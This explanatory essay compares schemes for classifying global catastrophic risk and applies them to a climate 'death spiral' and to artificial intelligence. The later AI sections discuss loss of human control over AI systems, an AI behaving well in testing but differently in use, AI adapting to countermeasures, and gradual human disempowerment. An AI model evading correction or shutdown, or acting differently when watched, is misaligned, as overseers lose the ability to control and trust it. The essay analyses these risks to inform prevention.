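Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted classes of risk that call for different policies, so they chose not to sort risks by the life-support system they damage. Natural and engineered pandemics may harm the same systems and spread in the same way, but a government would prevent them by different means. Conversely, restricting access to dangerous information could hinder many malicious groups, whichever systems they planned to attack. The researchers count 45 critical systems in the 2018 classification and see their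 own, coarser scheme as a complement to it.

Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima accident to examine regulation, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention it under leverage, because the tsunami struck a technology that concentrates great power in one place.

The three layers also allow a simple calculation. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 10%, 5% and 1%. Then p is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Halving any of the three halves the result. Cutting c from 10% to 5% therefore does as much good as cutting e from 1% to 0.5%, although the second change looks ten times smaller.

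Cotton-Barratt et al. conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers, since the cheapest improvements in each tend to run out. A large asteroid is an exception, because there would be little time to respond between the impact and its worldwide effects. They acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

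Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks in a way that suggests which policies would work but doesn't explain why governments might fail to adopt them. They credit Avin and colleagues' account of human failures with addressing that problem.

### One accident under three schemes

Suppose that an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory and travellers carry it around the world. Each scheme describes the accident differently:

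| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| System, spread and failure | The virus damages the lungs and overwhelms health care. It is a biological replicator that travels through transport networks. The failures include careless handling, understaffing and weak enforcement. |
| Hazard, vulnerability and exposure | The virus is the hazard. Perverse incentives and public distrust of the authorities are active vulnerabilities, and the lack of effective global institutions is a passive one. Research with another purpose creates an indirect exposure. |
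| Defence layers | The risk is an accident in origin, cascading in its growth and a vector risk at the end. |

Avin et al.'s scheme is the most useful for deciding whom to involve, because it covers everyone from the laboratory's managers to international inspectors. It also shows that protecting hospitals could help in other disasters. Liu et al.'s scheme better separates careless acts from missing safeguards, and it includes the distrust that could undermine a vaccination campaign long after the escape.

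The defence layers show when to act. A cascading risk grows through many steps, so detecting it early could save far more lives than the same effort a month later. If the virus had come from an animal instead of a laboratory, its origin would change from accident to natural, while its other two classes would stay the same. Avin and colleagues can make this distinction only with their third component. But "accident" covers both a well-run laboratory that was unlucky and a badly run one, and telling them apart requires the levels of human failure.

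The last layer matters much less for global catastrophic risk than for extinction. Isolated communities or stocked shelters might keep the species alive after a pandemic, but they could house only a tiny share of the population. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would be a global catastrophe whether or not the shelters worked.

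## The classification applied to climate change and artificial intelligence

The clearest evidence that researchers use the classification comes from the centre that produced it. The note in the 2024 reprint is about the centre's own research, and Sundaram and Mani, who present the classification in a UN review, work there too. They also describe later studies that take a similarly broad approach, such as Blong's 2021 analysis of sea-level rise, a volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a geomagnetic storm.

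### Climate change beyond heat

The fullest application of the classification is a 2021 study of climate change by Simon Beard and colleagues, including Avin. Beard et al. found no clear and credible account of how climate change would cause a global catastrophe, although many people had claimed that it could. They compared this with the state of research on nuclear war before 1983, when Carl Sagan described how a war could cause a nuclear winter.

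Several earlier assessments concentrated on heat stress, which could become a serious problem in some regions after about 7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and for most of the world's population after about 11°C. Warming of 7°C by 2100 is very unlikely even on the highest emissions pathway, so looking only at heat might make a climate catastrophe seem remote.

Beard and colleagues used the list of critical systems to show that some assessments of climate risk leave out food supply and government. Temperature and sea level belong near the bottom of the hierarchy, and heat stress acts on the human body. Food supply and government are at the top and could fail at much lower temperatures than those that would kill people directly.

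### The "global systems death spiral"

Beard et al. then described a loop between the biosphere, the food system and politics, which they called a "global systems death spiral":

1. Warming damages the biosphere. Species lose their habitats and some farmland turns to desert.
2. The damaged biosphere produces less food. Crops have fewer pollinators and poorer soil, while pests and plant diseases spread to new areas.
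3. Food shortages put governments under strain. Hunger can worsen conflicts and drive people from their homes, and weak states may collapse.
4. Weakened governments stop protecting nature. Nobody monitors the forests or enforces the law, so the biosphere deteriorates further and the loop begins again.

If the spiral continues long enough, a shrinking society might no longer have the energy and resources to reverse the damage. Its effects could also spread through all three groups of mechanisms. The atmosphere carries the warming, trade networks pass on shortages, and diseases, invasive species and fatalism about the climate spread by copying.

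Such a loop runs out of control only if its links are strong enough. If each turn causes half as much damage as the one before, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never exceeds twice the initial damage. If each turn causes 110% as much, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it. Beard et al. did not estimate this percentage, so they showed that a spiral is possible but not that climate change would start one.

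The evidence for some links is also mixed. Beard et al. cite a survey of studies that found clearer effects on violence from extreme weather than from long-term climate trends, and stronger effects on small-scale conflict than on war between states. For the first step, they cite an estimate that climate change could commit 15–37% of species to extinction by mid-century. A critic pointed out that a later synthesis of many studies estimated that 5% of species would be at risk with 2°C of warming and 16% with 4.3°C.

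When Beard et al. posted the paper online, the main objection was that crop yields were rising faster than climate change was reducing them. One commenter put the typical loss for major crops at up to 20% with 5°C of warming, and cited forecasts that yields would rise by 25% to 150% by 2050. A 25% rise would only cancel a 20% loss (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), leaving no extra food for a growing population. But warming is not expected to reach 5°C by 2050, so the loss by then should be smaller, which strengthens the critics' case.

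In their reply, Beard et al. said they had acknowledged the growth in food production. They were worried about sudden disruptions and about how damage to one critical system could affect others. One critic agreed with that approach but still thought the paper overstated the direct risk to food.

Both sides may be right, because average harvests can rise while the risk of crops failing in several exporting regions in the same year also rises. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that climate change alone would starve the world, but a weaker reason to doubt a spiral that begins with a few bad harvests and continues because governments respond badly.

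### What a fixed grid leaves out

The death spiral does not fit into the 2018 scenario table because the table cannot show links between cells, such as a later failure making an earlier one worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) describe three features of global risk that such a grid leaves out.

The first is the amplification of harm. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt et al. borrow the image of 100 ladders tied together against a wall. Tying them makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if one does, they all will. Similarly, trade helps a country survive a poor harvest but exposes it to failures elsewhere.

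Feedback occurs when a change in a system causes further change in that system. It can be stabilising, as when farmers plant more because grain prices are high, or destabilising, as in the death spiral. Two disasters with identical entries in the grid could therefore end very differently.

Latent risk arises from something that exists today but becomes dangerous only if the world changes. For example, a war or pandemic could interrupt a geoengineering programme, and the termination shock would then hit a society already struggling. The 2018 table lists termination shock separately and does not show that another scenario could set it off.

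### Artificial intelligence in the 2018 paper

Avin and colleagues give artificial intelligence little attention. Their scenario table includes AI only as a weapon, with no entry for AI accidents. In the introduction, they describe both accidents and weaponisation as "more speculative" than a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

In 2020, Ord ranked AI with harmful goals as the most probable cause of an existential catastrophe this century, at about 1 in 10. His estimate was subjective, and a risk can be both speculative and large. But the 2018 table does not show that some researchers considered AI accidents a leading danger.

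As with the two origins of a pandemic, whether an AI catastrophe starts as an accident or an attack matters mostly for prevention. Arms control might prevent an attack, while better testing might prevent a developer's mistake.

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut it down. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the 2018 classification to connect this danger with other catastrophic risks. They concluded that researchers need to study not only the AI system itself but also which critical systems it could affect, how the effects would spread and whether people could still intervene.

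Barrett et al. took little else from the classification. Their method comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson developed a way to find dangers that can arise even when every component works as designed. It represents an organisation or machine as a loop in which a controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out, the controlled process responds, and a sensor reports the result to the controller. In the version Barrett et al. examine, the controller is human and the process includes an AI system.

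An analyst then asks how each command could go wrong. The controller might not give it when it is needed, might give it when it is not, or might get its timing or duration wrong. For example, managers may refuse to order the shutdown of an AI system because their business depends on the system, or may give the order too late because the system acts faster than they can. They may also lift a restriction too early because there has been no accident so far, although that may have been luck.

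This method is more detailed than the 2018 scheme. Avin et al. treat "insufficient monitoring" as a single kind of failure, but Barrett et al. can distinguish a sensor that gives false information from a manager who misunderstands correct information. The first problem calls for better instruments and the second for better training.

Barrett et al. tested their method on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in online chats. They found it straightforward to apply, and many of the causes on their general list were relevant, but an invented case cannot show how many real dangers the list would miss. They also left out groups of interacting AI systems, systems that improve themselves, and the regulators above the human controller. These omissions matter because a global catastrophe would probably involve more than one organisation. They consider it an open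 question whether the method would work for AI much more capable than people.

### A hypothetical power failure

To illustrate how an AI disaster would fit the three components, suppose that electricity companies in 40 countries use the same AI service to balance supply and demand. The developer sends out a faulty update, and the service makes the same mistake everywhere, shutting down large parts of their grids.

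The critical system is utilities, and its failure soon affects water, health care and food.

The failure spreads through digital networks in two ways. The update reaches every electricity company at once, and the power cuts then disable the communications that engineers need for repairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the first a common-mode failure, in which services fail together because they share a weakness, and the second propagation, in which one failure contributes to another. Using several different AI services would help against the first, and independent radio links for repair crews against the second.

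The human failures occur at all four levels:

| Level | Failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | An operator trusts the service and ignores a strange reading | Practice with simulated faults |
| Interpersonal | The developer's engineers see a worrying test result but do not warn the electricity companies | A direct line for reporting doubts |
| Institutional | The companies have dismissed the staff who could run the grid without AI | Trained crews and regular manual operation |
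| Beyond institutional | Each country's regulator assumes that another has checked the service | Joint inspections with a named lead regulator |

Turning off the AI service would prevent further mistakes but would not restore the power. If the companies no longer had people who could run the grid, turning off the service might make the blackout worse.

Even so, most versions of this accident would fall far short of a global catastrophe. For 10% of humanity to die, the power would probably have to stay off for months across much of the world, while repairs, emergency supplies and foreign aid all failed.

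### One company and collective action

The difference between the institutional level and the one above it matters especially for AI, because several companies are developing similar systems. Suppose one company is two weeks ahead of its nearest rival in building a dangerous capability. A six-week pause by the leader alone would delay the capability by only two weeks, while a six-week pause by both companies would delay it by six.

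A pause by one company can still be worthwhile, since the company may use the time to make its own system safer, but it cannot replace an agreement. The classification places the company's decision at the institutional level and treats the lack of an agreement as a failure beyond that level.

Barrett and colleagues give several reasons why such agreements are difficult. Companies and countries may relax their safety rules to gain an advantage over more careful rivals. They may know different things about the risks, or disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and sometimes no one feels responsible for setting the rules.

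Barrett et al. also cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a weak argument against cooperation, because governments do not need a perfect voting method to sign a treaty. Competition and mistrust are probably much bigger obstacles.

### AI in several roles

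AI may have several roles in a catastrophe, whereas an asteroid has only one. An AI system could be the hazard if it disrupted a power grid. It could help spread the harm if people used it to produce false emergency instructions. It could also weaken prevention if officials relied on it to detect the danger and it failed to do so.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes harm driven by AI's own actions, intentional harm that AI helps a person cause, and harm from interactions between technology and institutions. These categories overlap, and the 2018 scheme can record all of them only if the analyst describes what the AI does in each component. A single letter in a table would hide the differences, as well as AI's benefits, such as finding faults in the grid or helping to defend computer networks.

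A second difficulty is that AI might adapt to countermeasures. Unlike an asteroid, a sufficiently capable AI system might anticipate how people would respond and change its plans, so a measure that worked once might later fail. Beard et al. had included this problem among the ways a danger could defeat human resilience, alongside changes that are too profound, rapid or complex for people to adapt to.

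Viruses also adapt by evolving, and human attackers by changing their tactics. Some AI disasters, such as the faulty update, don't require adaptation. But where adaptation is possible, an entry in the strategy table would need regular retesting. Barrett et al. warn that an AI system may behave well during testing and differently in use, so even a successful test might not be conclusive.

### A gradual loss of human influence

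The classification is hardest to apply when there is no sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI system abruptly causes a catastrophe, with "accumulative" risks. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has made propaganda more persuasive and surveillance more common, people have lost trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too divided to cooperate.

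The 2018 scheme can easily describe the cyberattack, but the years before it are harder to describe because a safety boundary may move without anyone crossing it. For example, a city that could once manage for 30 days without electricity may lose its emergency stores and skilled staff, and then manage for only five. A ten-day blackout that it could once have survived would then be a disaster. An analyst who measured only the length of blackouts would miss this change.

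One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports the claim that harm can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason for better monitoring and computer simulations. She proposes a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she does not say how much disruption would be too much, and without a threshold these bodies would not know when to act.

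People might also lose control of their future without any collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. People could still be numerous, healthy and rich, so a threshold based on deaths would not capture this loss.

The same paper separates the two routes with a formula, here in simplified notation:

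P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss after a catastrophe. If, to use invented figures, an AI catastrophe has a 2% probability, Q is 90%, and a gradual loss without a catastrophe has a 0.5% probability, then the total probability of permanent loss is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.007, or 0.7%. More than two-thirds of this risk comes from gradual loss, which an analyst who considered only sudden disasters would miss.

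The classification could cover gradual loss by treating human decision-making as a critical system. Beard et al. took a step in this direction when they included politics in their death spiral. The safety boundary would then be the point at which people could no longer take back the decisions they had handed to AI.

That point would be hard to identify, because delegation is not dangerous in itself. A hospital that uses AI to plan its operations can still stop using it if the staff know how to do the planning themselves. If they had forgotten how to plan, a legal right to switch off the AI would be of little use. Running the hospital without AI for a week each year would reveal such dependence while there was still time to reverse it.
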